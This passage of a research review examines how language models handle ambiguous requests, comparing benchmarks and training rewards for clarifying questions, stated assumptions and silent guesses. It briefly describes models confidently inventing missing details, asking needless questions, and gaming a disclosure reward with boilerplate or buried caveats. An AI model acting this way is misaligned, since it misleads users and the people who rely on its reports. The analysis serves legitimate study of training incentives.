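| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The second column of figures suggests that the models are worse at knowing when a question is ambiguous than the title implies. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the unambiguous ones, so its label carried almost no information. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, applying the label to ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than to unambiguous ones. Even so, if GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it considered a request ambiguous, it would have interrupted users on half of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often than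 any other model, but it asked about clear questions just as often as ambiguous ones.

When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking about 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%, and GPT-4o went from 0.5% to zero. The passages did not generally help the models recognise ambiguous questions. GPT-4o called only 62% of them ambiguous with passages, compared with 80% without. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that models treat the presence of relevant text as a sign that the question is answerable. That would be a problem for assistants that search the web before replying, since finding a page about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film could lead them to answer without considering the 1967 one.

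The models may also have asked so rarely because their task in the first test was to answer each question directly. They might ask more often in an ordinary conversation.

More importantly, the study doesn't distinguish a stated assumption from a silent guess. GPT-5-nano was told to label any substantive reply as an answer, and it had no label for replies that say which interpretation they chose. "Scarlett Johansson" and "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" would receive the same labels, as would a list covering both films. A reply that gave an answer and then added "Did you mean the 1967 film?" would count as both an answer and a question.

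The labels also contain errors. A reply should count as "only answered" if it contains an answer and neither a question nor a refusal. At least 99.2% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions should meet this definition, but the reported figure is 91.7%. Labeling errors by GPT-5-nano are a more likely cause than replies that disclosed an assumption, because a gap of similar size appears for unambiguous questions.

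Su and Cardie also asked the models about each reading of the ambiguous questions separately. These questions had an average of 4.3 readings each, and GPT-4.1 answered every reading correctly for only 21% of them, so it usually could not have given a complete list of correct answers.

The second concerns identifying what makes a question ambiguous. Compared with people, most models attributed ambiguity too often to a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that overlooks this might add a note about something else, which would take time to read without helping the user find the mistake.

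The ten models are also fairly old. None belongs to the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families, so the results are weak evidence about whether OpenAI's current models follow its current instructions. The paper lists the Anthropic models as Claude 3.5 in the text but as versions of Claude 4.5 in an appendix table.

### Whether models follow the rule

*Knowing but Not Showing* treats a direct answer to an ambiguous question as a failure. Under the Model Spec's 2025 rule, GPT-4.1 was right to answer first, but answering without stating its assumption would be a failure. Its 99.5% rate of answering doesn't show how often it stated its assumption, so it may have followed the rule almost always or almost never.

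Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested more directly whether models follow developers' published rules. They divided the April 2025 Model Spec into 46 statements, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each, and kept 20 per statement. Models replied to the prompts, and other models judged whether each reply followed the statement. They did the same with 49 statements from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, the principles it uses to train Claude, and with 23 of Google's rules for a dialogue agent called Sparrow.

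Anthropic averaged 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64 when each developer's model both wrote the replies and judged them against that developer's own rules. These averages cover everything from refusals to political opinions, so they don't measure how well the models handle unclear requests. The developers' models were also tested differently, and one developer's rules may be easier to satisfy than another's.

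Ahmed and colleagues plot a separate score for each OpenAI statement, but their main text gives no figure for the clarification rule. Any figure would need careful interpretation because, with 20 prompts, one changed verdict moves a judge's score by five percentage points. The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad replies, not to match what users typically ask. Their tests stop after one reply, so they can't show whether a user would have noticed a wrong assumption.

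The judges had trouble with the wording of some rules. One tells models to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The clarification rule gives a judge less guidance, since "when appropriate" could excuse either asking or not asking. The rule's first half is easier to check, because a judge with AmbigQA's list of readings could look for a sentence that identifies the reading the model used. The judge could count "In the 2016 film" as a disclosure and "If I understand what you mean" as a failure.

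When OpenAI published the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document and said it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had reported in February 2025 that the company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test each principle.

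## Do training rewards and graders credit a question, a guess or a stated assumption?

A written rule changes what a model does only if training rewards replies that follow it. The training score may favour a question or a guess regardless of what the rule says. How well a stated assumption scores depends largely on whether scoring stops at the first answer or continues until the user has had a chance to correct the assumption.

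### Scoring a single reply

Suppose a judge is choosing between two replies to the film request. One lists five films, and the other asks "Does the budget apply to both genres?" The judge will often choose the list, because the benefit of the question appears only in later turns. *When to Ask, When to Answer* cites evidence that language models do less than people to check that they have understood, and gives labels on single replies as a possible reason.

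Such labels probably give little credit to stated assumptions either. A judge who reads the request the same way as the model will find "I applied the 20M budget to both genres" redundant. A judge who reads it differently will learn from that sentence that the list is wrong, and might otherwise have missed the mistake. Unless judges deliberately give credit for openness, stating the assumption could lower the score in both cases.

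Rewards for correct final answers also seem to discourage models from expressing doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer or with missing details. It measured how often models abstained when they should have, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification. One comparison used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, made the model abstain less often.

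Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention was on average 24% lower in two models fine-tuned for reasoning than in versions without that training. These models often invented missing details and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. If the interface hides the reasoning, the user sees the guess without the doubts.

### Scoring the rest of the conversation

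One remedy is to simulate the next few turns before scoring a reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) uses simulated turns to decide which reply the training data marks as better. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this signal is binary, so it doesn't show how much better a reply was. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards each reply according to its effects on simulated later turns.

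For the film request, one simulated user might want the budget to apply to both genres, and another might want it to apply only to the thrillers. A question leads to the right list for both, but the list of five satisfies only the first user. Looking ahead therefore raises a question's score. Whether it makes the model ask more often depends on what the simulated user can do after a wrong answer.

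Suppose the model's preferred reading is right 70% of the time. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.2. Users notice 90% of misreadings after a stated assumption and 50% after a silent guess. The table uses these invented figures to show the average reward under three scoring rules.

| Reply | Conversation ends at the answer | User can correct the answer | User can correct it, and an uncorrected misreading earns −1 |
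|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stated assumption | 0.7 | 0.916 | 0.886 |
| Silent guess | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

If the conversation ends at the answer, training favours the question and scores both kinds of guess the same. If the user can correct the answer, the stated assumption earns 0.7 from correct readings and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216 from misreadings that the user corrects, for a total of 0.916. The question then has the lowest score. A reward that covers several later turns can therefore reduce asking, if those turns include corrections. REVOIR, for example, asked fewer than half as many questions when its simulated user could correct it.

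The middle column also scores silent guesses above questions, which is a bad incentive for a model that rarely states its assumptions. The last column prevents this by subtracting a point when the user ends up with a wrong answer. The silent guess then scores lower than the question, because half of its misreadings go uncorrected.

A stated assumption loses its advantage if the simulated user notices every mistake. In the middle column, a silent guess and a stated assumption would then both earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. A length penalty like the one Berant and colleagues use would make the silent guess the highest-scoring reply. This is a practical problem because REVOIR's test and Dutta and colleagues' framework both use simulated users that check every answer.

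### How CIGAsk rewards questions

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, rewards questions directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. Their main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Sixteen percent of the questions are ambiguous.

One question asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" in a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asked "Could you provide more context?", got no new information from the reply, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and correctly answered 73,260.

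To reward the more useful question, CIGAsk adds a score called counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply to the question in the conversation and once with that reply removed:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If learning the year raises the probability of "73,260" from 10% to 50%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.61. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, which gives 0.48. If the reply to a vague question leaves the probability at 10%, the gain is zero. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying, so one revealing reply can't dominate the reward.

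The copy stays frozen so that the standard doesn't change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, it asked for clarification on 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% with the frozen copy, and its answers got worse.

The other addition is the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, which depends on whether the dataset labels a question ambiguous. For an ambiguous question, the model gains 0.3 if it asks for clarification and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. For a clear question, it loses 0.3 if it asks and gets nothing extra if it doesn't.

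The bonus doesn't depend on how likely each reading is, so a model that is 99% sure what the user means still loses 0.3 by answering an ambiguous question directly. Asking also raises the expected bonus whenever the probability of an "ambiguous" label exceeds one third, because asking instead of not asking adds 0.6 if the label is "ambiguous" and subtracts 0.3 if it is "clear".

To see what each addition does, Li and colleagues trained versions of the larger model without one or both. All four versions also received a reward based on how closely the words of the final answer matched the correct answer.

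| Training reward | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both additions | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Even without either addition, a useful question should have raised the reward, since it could improve the answer and the reward formula did not penalise asking. The model still rarely asked. A likely reason is that it never asked on PACIFIC before reinforcement learning began, and training can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs in practice conversations. Stated assumptions could face the same problem. A model that almost never writes "I applied the 20M budget to both genres" might need examples of such sentences before any reward could encourage them.

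The bonus also led to many unnecessary questions. Out of 100 PACIFIC questions, the full version would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about six in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

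CIGAsk does not allow a stated assumption. Its prompt tells the model to answer with "ONLY the value, no explanation", and the answer ends the conversation. A model that added the year would also lose points. Under the usual word-matching score, "73,260 in 2019" would get 0.5 instead of 1, because only one of its three words is in the correct answer. Li and colleagues also tested on AmbigNQ, the AmbigQA questions, where they required an exact match, so an answer with an added label would score zero.

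They also count it as a failed question when the model restates the user's request as a statement. When they removed the bonus, the failure rate among clarification attempts roughly doubled. In some failures, the model only restated the user's request. In others, it wrote a question and then a plausible answer without waiting for the user. Either way, the simulated user had nothing to respond to and revealed little.

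A restatement that repeats the ambiguous wording should fail. But a real user who reads "You want the 2019 figure" can see what to correct, much as telephone callers could with implicit confirmation. Whether that restatement fails depends partly on the simulated user, which is prompted to answer only the point the assistant asks about.

The quality of the simulated user affects the model's questions too. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user, and only one of the eight replies they checked matched the user's intended meaning. In one case, the user meant selling and administrative expenses, but the simulator answered "Research and development". A model trained with this simulator asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. Simulating corrections is harder still, because the simulated user must have the right reading and yet sometimes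 fail to notice that the answer uses another.

### When questions lower the reward

*When to Ask, When to Answer* subtracts points for questions instead of adding them. In its test, a user refers to an item in a shop, and the assistant has a list of the items the user could mean. The right item earns 1, the wrong one earns −1, and each question costs 0.1. The average reward is therefore

(2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

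Off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-7B, given no instructions about the task, earned a reward 0.098 lower than a method that never asked questions. According to the reward formula, about 0.078 of this gap came from the penalty for its questions and 0.02 from slightly lower accuracy. The model asked something in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Very few of its questions were about which item the user meant. Most offered other help, such as putting something in the user's cart. The result therefore shows that irrelevant questions are wasteful, but gives little evidence about relevant ones.

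The reward strongly favours a relevant question. A guess earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that it is right. A single question that resolves the ambiguity earns 0.9, so guessing is better only if p is above 95%. A model trained to imitate the best sequence of questions earned 0.938. It asked about every ambiguous item and no others. The test made this easy, though, because the list for a clear request contained only one item.

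Rewarding whole conversations can still reinforce redundant questions. Both this study and CIGAsk use versions of GRPO, a training method that has the model try the same request several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. This study's version gives every word the model wrote in a conversation the same credit, so a redundant question in a successful conversation is reinforced as much as a useful one.

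In one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions partway through training. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

With GRPO, a model also learns nothing from a request if every attempt earns the same reward. If the model makes the same guess each time but discloses it in only some attempts, a reward based on the answer alone scores them all the same. Here, the answer is only an item's number, so the model couldn't explain its choice anyway.

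### How graders treat stated assumptions

Benchmark graders also matter, because developers use benchmark results to compare models and can use a grader's output as a training reward. Three recent graders treat stated assumptions differently.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes 750 programming tasks ambiguous by removing the goal, removing constraints, or replacing precise terms with vague ones. It measures how much of the missing information an agent asks about and how many turns this takes. It instructs agents not to guess when the user's intent is unclear, and the conversation ends once the agent writes code. An agent that states an assumption and starts coding therefore gets no credit for stating it, and the user can't correct it.

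In a separate analysis of failures, Li and colleagues list "I will assume the data is sorted" as an example of a "hallucinated constraint" that bypasses clarification. They classify code written on an unacknowledged guess separately, as a "silent failure". The benchmark's scores don't reflect this distinction, since neither reply asks for the missing information.

One of their examples suggests that the line between the two categories is unclear. The request is "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", and the original task was to sort the list by that key. CodeLlama-70B replies with code "to sort the list of dictionaries by ID in ascending order". The analysis treats this as a guess that ignores the ambiguity, but the reply states both the operation and the order. The original task didn't specify an order, so ascending, Python's default, was probably fine. A user who wanted the opposite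 could have corrected it in one word.

ClarEval's strictness makes more sense when so much information is missing that a guess will usually be wrong. One task originally asked for the sum of the even numbers in a list, but the full text of the ambiguous version is "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." GPT-4o solved 89% of tasks when it was given the omitted information and 9% when it wasn't. If p is 0.09 and the other figures in the illustration stay the same, a stated assumption earns about 0.75 when users can correct it, less than the 0.8 for a question.

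*LHAW*, the benchmark that removes details from long tasks, uses a language model to diagnose problems in attempts where the agent asked questions. One label, for false confidence, applies when an agent "states or demonstrates assumptions without seeking validation", so it covers both stated and silent assumptions. An invitation to correct the assumption, such as "If you meant it only for the thrillers, tell me", might count as seeking validation, but the definition is unclear on this. The label doesn't affect the task score, which depends on the result of the work.

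*LHAW* also tests agents with a note that the user is very busy and that agents should "make a reasonable assumption" about minor details. An agent that made such an assumption and told the user about it could still meet the definition of false confidence. The label can reasonably apply to an agent that assumes a critical detail, but it needs an exception for assumptions the user has authorised.

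Kirichenko and colleagues use a more permissive judge. Their prompt tells the judge to accept a reply that acknowledges the ambiguity in a question, even if the reply then answers each interpretation. The judge must reject a single answer "without any disclaimers of ambiguity", which implies that a single answer with a disclaimer can pass.

| Reply | ClarEval's scores | LHAW's false-confidence label | AbstentionBench's judge |
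|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant question | Give credit | Does not apply | Accepts |
| Silent guess | Give no credit | Applies | Rejects |
| Stated assumption | Give no credit | Applies unless the agent seeks validation | Appears to accept if the reply acknowledges the ambiguity |
| Answer for each reading | Give no credit | Not specified | Accepts if the reply acknowledges the ambiguity |

Even the most permissive judge might reject a clearly stated assumption. "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson" shows which reading the model chose, but not that another exists. "This question is ambiguous, but the answer is Scarlett Johansson" flags the ambiguity without identifying the film. The prompt's wording seems to favour the second reply, although the first would be more useful to someone who meant the 1967 film.

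The graders also differ on whether a model should combine several questions in one message. Li and colleagues praise GPT-5-Coder for doing so, because it takes fewer turns. *LHAW*'s judge counts a message with several distinct questions as poor question quality, since the user may not answer them all. It found problems with question quality in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something. A model trained to score well with one of these graders could score worse with the other without becoming more or less helpful.

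### Rewarding disclosure without rewarding boilerplate

A reward can indirectly encourage a model to state its assumptions, because doing so makes corrections more likely. This works only if the conversation continues after the answer and the simulated user notices disclosed misreadings more often than silent ones. In the illustration, the gain from disclosure is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096, where 0.3 is the chance of a misreading and 0.4 is the rise in the notice rate. If a length penalty on the disclosure exceeds this gain, training will favour the silent guess. When the model is 95% confident in its reading, the gain is only 0.016, so even a small penalty would train it to omit the disclosure, which users hardly need in that case.

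The reward signal for stating an assumption would also be noisy. A stated assumption and a silent guess get the same reward when the model has understood the request correctly, so the benefit of stating it appears only in the minority of conversations that begin with a misreading. Detecting that benefit reliably would take many practice conversations.

The alternative is to reward the disclosure itself, which works even if the conversation ends at the answer. Saparina and Lapata's method, for example, checks a set of labelled answers against the known readings. A cruder reward might add 0.1 whenever a judge finds any stated assumption. A model could exploit that reward by adding "I have assumed the standard interpretation of your request" to every reply. If the conversation ended at the answer, a reply with this sentence would score the same as one with "I applied the 20M budget to both genres",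 0.8 on average in the illustration. The sentence also fits any request, so the model wouldn't have to find out what was ambiguous.

Allowing corrections would give the model a reason to be specific. If boilerplate leaves the notice rate at 50%, it earns 0.82 + 0.1 = 0.92, while the specific sentence earns 1.016. But this incentive is weak when the reading is almost certainly right, and the model would still get the 0.1 for boilerplate on clear requests.

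A less obvious trick would be to disclose something true but unimportant, such as "I assumed you wanted the titles in English." A model could also list a dozen assumptions and bury the important one among them. A judge that checks every line would find it, but a hurried user might miss it. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge would be a risky source of reward for similar reasons, because under its prompt neither accuracy nor verbosity matters when deciding whether a reply abstains. That is reasonable for measuring abstention, but in training it could reward long, vague caveats.

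A better check could adapt CIGAsk's information gain. A separate model would see the request and its possible readings, and estimate which reading the answer uses, first without the stated assumption and then with it. "I applied the 20M budget to both genres" would make the reading obvious. "I have assumed the standard interpretation" would barely change the estimate and earn no reward, as would the sentence about English titles. The check would still need a length limit. It would also need a list of readings, which datasets such as AmbigQA include but most real requests don't.

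## Can a model be trained to choose between answering, listing readings and asking?

A reward with one fixed penalty per question treats all users alike. But someone who is driving can't skim a long list, while someone at a desk may prefer a list to another round of messages. To account for such differences, Berant and colleagues trained a language model whose prompt states a penalty per question and a penalty per word for each request. The model, called the Steerable Grounding Policy and published in December 2025, learns to choose the reply that scores best under those penalties. "Grounding" is the linguists' term for establishing that two speakers understand each other.

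### The actions and the reward

The assistant can answer on one reading, list several readings (a multi-answer), or ask a clarifying question. It may ask only once and must then answer or give a multi-answer.

The simulated user knows the intended reading. Suppose the request is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" and the user means the 2016 film. If the assistant asks which film, the simulated user says the 2016 one. If the assistant asks about something the reading doesn't settle, the simulated user says it doesn't know. When the assistant gives a single answer, the simulated user passes it on for scoring. When the assistant gives answers for several readings, the simulated user picks the one that matches the intended reading and passes that on. Its instructions forbid it to use its own knowledge.

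The score for the conversation is

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the assistant's final reply)

Accuracy measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. In training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5, which gives nine penalty settings.

If δ is the expected gain in accuracy, a question is worth asking when α < δ, and a multi-answer that adds m words is worth giving when β·m < δ. This is a value-of-information test in accuracy points. Suppose the model knows both voice actors and the two films are equally likely. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" then has an expected accuracy of 50, and asking or listing raises it to 100, so δ = 50. The list "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film, Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film" has 12 words instead of 2, so m = 10.

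| Costs | Guess | Ask, then answer | List both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 0.7 | 48.6 | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| α = 20, β = 0.7 | 48.6 | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| α = 20, β = 5 | 40 | 70 | 40 |

At β = 0.7, the ten extra words subtract 7 points, so the list is better than asking a question when the penalty for asking is 20 points, but worse when it is 2. At β = 5, the extra words subtract 50 points, which cancels the gain.

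If the model can't name the 1967 actor, δ is zero and it should guess.

### Training step by step

Berant and colleagues use Reinforced Self-Training, in which a model practises, and then learns to imitate its best attempts. Each round has five steps:

1. The assistant and the simulated user hold 192 conversations about each question, with costs that vary at random.
2. A filter discards conversations with very low accuracy (below 10 on AmbigQA and 40 on PACIFIC) and those in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's answer.
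3. For each cost setting, the program averages the reward of each action sequence within each reading and then across readings. It selects the sequence with the highest average.
4. For each reading, it keeps the highest-scoring conversation that followed the selected sequence.
5. Fine-tuning trains the assistant to reproduce its own turns from those conversations when it sees the same costs.

The process runs three times, each time with conversations from the newest version of the assistant. The simulated user stays the same.

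Averaging scores across readings keeps training from reinforcing a lucky guess. At α = 20 and β = 5, answering "Scarlett Johansson" scores 90 if the user meant the 2016 film and −10 if they meant the 1967 one, for an average of 40. Asking scores 70 in both cases, so the program keeps conversations in which the assistant asked. If it instead kept the single best conversation, it would keep the lucky guess and teach the assistant to guess.

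Berant and colleagues tested this by training for one round without the averaging. On ambiguous PACIFIC questions the reward fell only slightly, from 45.75 to 44.80. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions it fell from 2.03 to −11.54. The penalties for questions and words roughly doubled there, while accuracy was slightly higher without averaging (18.35 compared with 17.26), so the drop apparently didn't come from more guessing. One possible reason is that a model with patchy knowledge can also get the answer right by luck after asking a question or giving a long list, and training then reinforces the unneeded questions and words.

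The filter may weaken the protection against lucky guesses because it runs before the averaging. If it discards every "Scarlett Johansson" answer given to users who meant the 1967 film, those failures can't lower the average for guessing. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to treat a reading whose guesses were all discarded. The problem could be common on AmbigQA, where 66% of conversations failed the accuracy threshold in the first round and 52% in the third.

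### Results on AmbigQA and PACIFIC

The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, as both assistant and simulated user. On AmbigQA it answers from memory. After filtering, the test set has 382 questions, about two thirds of them ambiguous.

The other dataset, *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), contains 2,757 conversations about tables and text in financial documents. Postgraduates in finance and similar subjects adapted questions from an earlier dataset and made some ambiguous by leaving out a detail. For example, "What were the write-offs of lease and loan receivables in December 2019?" became "What were the write-offs in December 2019?" A second annotator then asked which portfolio segment the user meant.

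Context also affects which questions are ambiguous. For example, "How about 2018?" is incomplete on its own but clear after a question about long-term debt.

In the original task, the assistant should always ask when a question is ambiguous, but Berant and colleagues also allow guesses and lists. They test on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, although only 13% of the turns in the full dataset call for clarification. The table gives results for the ambiguous questions, averaged over all nine cost settings.

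| Strategy | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA accuracy | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 6.63 | 19.94 | 54.32 | 65.73 |
| Always answer | 1.32 | 14.33 | 42.44 | 52.25 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.59 | 16.30 | 45.48 | 62.70 |
| Always list | −46.48 | 15.67 | −21.39 | 54.63 |

The trained policy also did best on clear questions, scoring 31.36 on AmbigQA and 65.70 on PACIFIC, compared with 26.73 and 56.91 for always answering.

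Gemma gains little from clarification when it doesn't know the answers. The fixed strategy of always asking raised its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions by only 2 points, so the average gain from asking was barely enough to offset the middle value of α. On PACIFIC, where the answers are in the document, the gain was 10 points.

The very low reward for always listing depends heavily on β, the penalty per word. The AmbigQA figures imply replies of about 32 words, if their length was similar at every penalty setting. At β = 5, a reply of that length loses 160 points, more than a perfect answer earns. The film example suggests that this penalty is steep. If losing 30 minutes to a wrong list equals 100 points, a two-minute question takes away about 7 points, and β = 5 is equivalent to a minute and a half per word. Reading time matters more for trivia, where a wrong answer does less harm,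 but β = 5 is still extreme for text on a screen.

Some of the policy's advantage comes from better answers rather than better choices of action. Fine-tuning Gemma only on its best direct answers raised its reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions from 1.32 to 3.64, over 40% of the full method's improvement. On clear AmbigQA questions, the model trained this way received a reward of 30.99, almost as high as the policy's 31.36.

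Training also improved the model's clarifying questions. One PACIFIC user asked in which year "Transition costs and project assets" were below 100 million, but the table listed that item in two categories. The untrained model asked what "less than 100 million" meant and then gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which category the user meant and got the year right.

### How often the policy asks unnecessary questions

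On clear AmbigQA questions, the trained policy asked for clarification 26.46% of the time, compared with 64.78% for Gemma given only a prompt describing the task and the reward. On ambiguous questions, the rates were 40.25% and 66.83%. These figures average over all penalty settings. In a third of them α is zero, so an unnecessary question doesn't reduce the reward. The 26.46% therefore doesn't measure how often the policy would needlessly question a user who minds being asked.

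On PACIFIC, training had the opposite effect. The prompted model asked for clarification on 4.82% of clear questions and 17.99% of ambiguous ones, while the trained policy did so on 20.56% and 42.86%. If 13% of requests were ambiguous, as in the full dataset, about three quarters of the trained policy's clarifying questions would go to users whose requests were already clear.

### Whether the costs change its behaviour

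A steerable model should ask less often as α rises and list readings less often as β rises. Berant and colleagues compared their trained model with two larger Google models that were only prompted. The table shows how often each model asked or listed readings on AmbigQA.

| Model | Asked at α = 0 | Asked at α = 2 | Asked at α = 20 | Listed at β = 0.1 | Listed at β = 0.7 | Listed at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
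| Trained policy | 54.78% | 42.71% | 18.34% | 28.91% | 14.60% | 9.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.58% | 34.19% | 49.59% | 24.40% | 21.95% | 25.28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.86% | 29.75% | 22.42% | 67.43% | 64.91% | 58.10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction, so later models may need less training to follow numerical costs. It was also more accurate than the trained policy on ambiguous questions, with 30.55 against 19.94, but its long lists reduced its reward to −19.93. (The paper's comparison with Gemini prints the policy's scores for clear questions one column out of place, so the scores given earlier come from its main results.)

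A policy could ask less overall and still drop the wrong questions. To test this, Berant and colleagues estimated the best action sequence for each request at different costs. When the cost α rose from 0 to 20, the policy correctly added or dropped a question in 45% of the AmbigQA cases and 62% of the PACIFIC cases where it should have. When the cost β rose from 0.1 to 5, the policy correctly changed its use of lists in only 9% of the AmbigQA cases and 14% of the PACIFIC cases where it should have. They suggest this is because the untrained model produced better practice conversations with questions than with lists.

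The policy also responded sensibly to penalty values that fell between those used in training. The method had less effect on Qwen 3 4B, a smaller model from another family. Even with no penalty for asking, it asked questions in only 6.34% of PACIFIC conversations after training. It had asked in about 3% before training, so it had few successful questions to imitate.

### What the reward leaves out

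Accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was still only 19.94 out of 100, and the measure gives credit for partly wrong answers. In one published example, the policy asks a sensible question about when Frontier took over Verizon's business in California, then answers "April 1, 2017" instead of "April 1, 2016". Two of the three words match, so the answer would score about 67. The paper also reports a reward of 6.63 with a narrow confidence interval of 6.3 to 7.0, which seems to reflect variation between the many conversations and not the uncertainty from testing on a few hundred questions.

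Training treats all annotated readings as equally likely, which makes some safe guesses look risky. The algorithm allows unequal probabilities, so better data could fix this.

The limit of one question suits these datasets, where most ambiguous requests have one unclear point. Longer exchanges may be harder to learn. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, some shop requests need two or three questions. A reinforcement-learning method called ArCHer earned a high average reward, but it answered after the right number of questions in only 34.2% of the cases that needed three. A model trained to imitate the best sequence did so in 66.7%.

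Someone also has to supply the costs α and β. Few users could put a number on how much they dislike being asked questions, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring these costs from feedback to future work.

For stated assumptions, the most important omission is that the conversation ends once the assistant answers. The simulated user's instructions include an example in which the user wants the British release date of the first Harry Potter book. The assistant replies, "I think you mean when the movie came out, and that was in 2001." The simulated user knows this is the wrong reading but still returns "2001" as its final answer. In the earlier inequality, this makes the notice rate zero, so disclosing the assumption can't prevent any harm.

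The assistant's prompt classes a reply as an ordinary answer if it gives one reading and asks whether the user meant something else. The reward then penalises the extra words. Adding the label "In the 2016 film" to "Scarlett Johansson" lowers the score by 0.4 points at β = 0.1 and by 20 at β = 5, with no offsetting gain. Because training keeps the highest-scoring conversation for each reading, it would favour the same correct answer without the label. Labels are more useful in a multi-answer, where the simulated user needs them to find the right entry.

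### Follow-up work in 2026

The most direct comparison is with CIGAsk, the method that rewards informative questions. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk on Gemma 2 9B and reported an accuracy of 77.4 on PACIFIC, against 72.6 for the Steerable Grounding Policy. But the policy's average gives equal weight to its scores on ambiguous and clear questions, while only 16% of CIGAsk's test set was ambiguous. Reweighting the policy's scores to that mix gives about 77.3, which removes almost all of the difference.

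CIGAsk was still more selective about when to ask, but that comparison is also uneven, because the policy's rates include settings with no penalty for asking and others with a 20-point penalty. Li and colleagues had to rely on published figures because the policy's training code was not fully available.

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a question more directly. They pause a practice conversation and continue it from there several times, with the same hidden user goal. In some continuations the agent first asks about a particular detail, and in others it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking its own question. The difference in average score is the estimated value of asking about that detail.

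A small model called the controller is trained to predict this difference from the conversation alone. It isn't given the hidden goal, so its predictions tend towards the average over the goals that fit the conversation, much as the Steerable Grounding Policy averages over readings. This averaging reduces the effect of any one goal for which a lucky guess made a question look worthless.

The value of a question changes during training because the agent gets better at using answers and at working without them. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller, which gave higher average scores than freezing it in all six comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, their method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel-planning task and by 6.5 points at judging whether a request lacked necessary information.

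CLEAT has no separate action for listing readings and doesn't take the user's own costs as an input. Its controller asks whenever the predicted gain is above zero. Raising that threshold to α might make it steerable without retraining, but the agent could still ask a question after the controller had decided against it.

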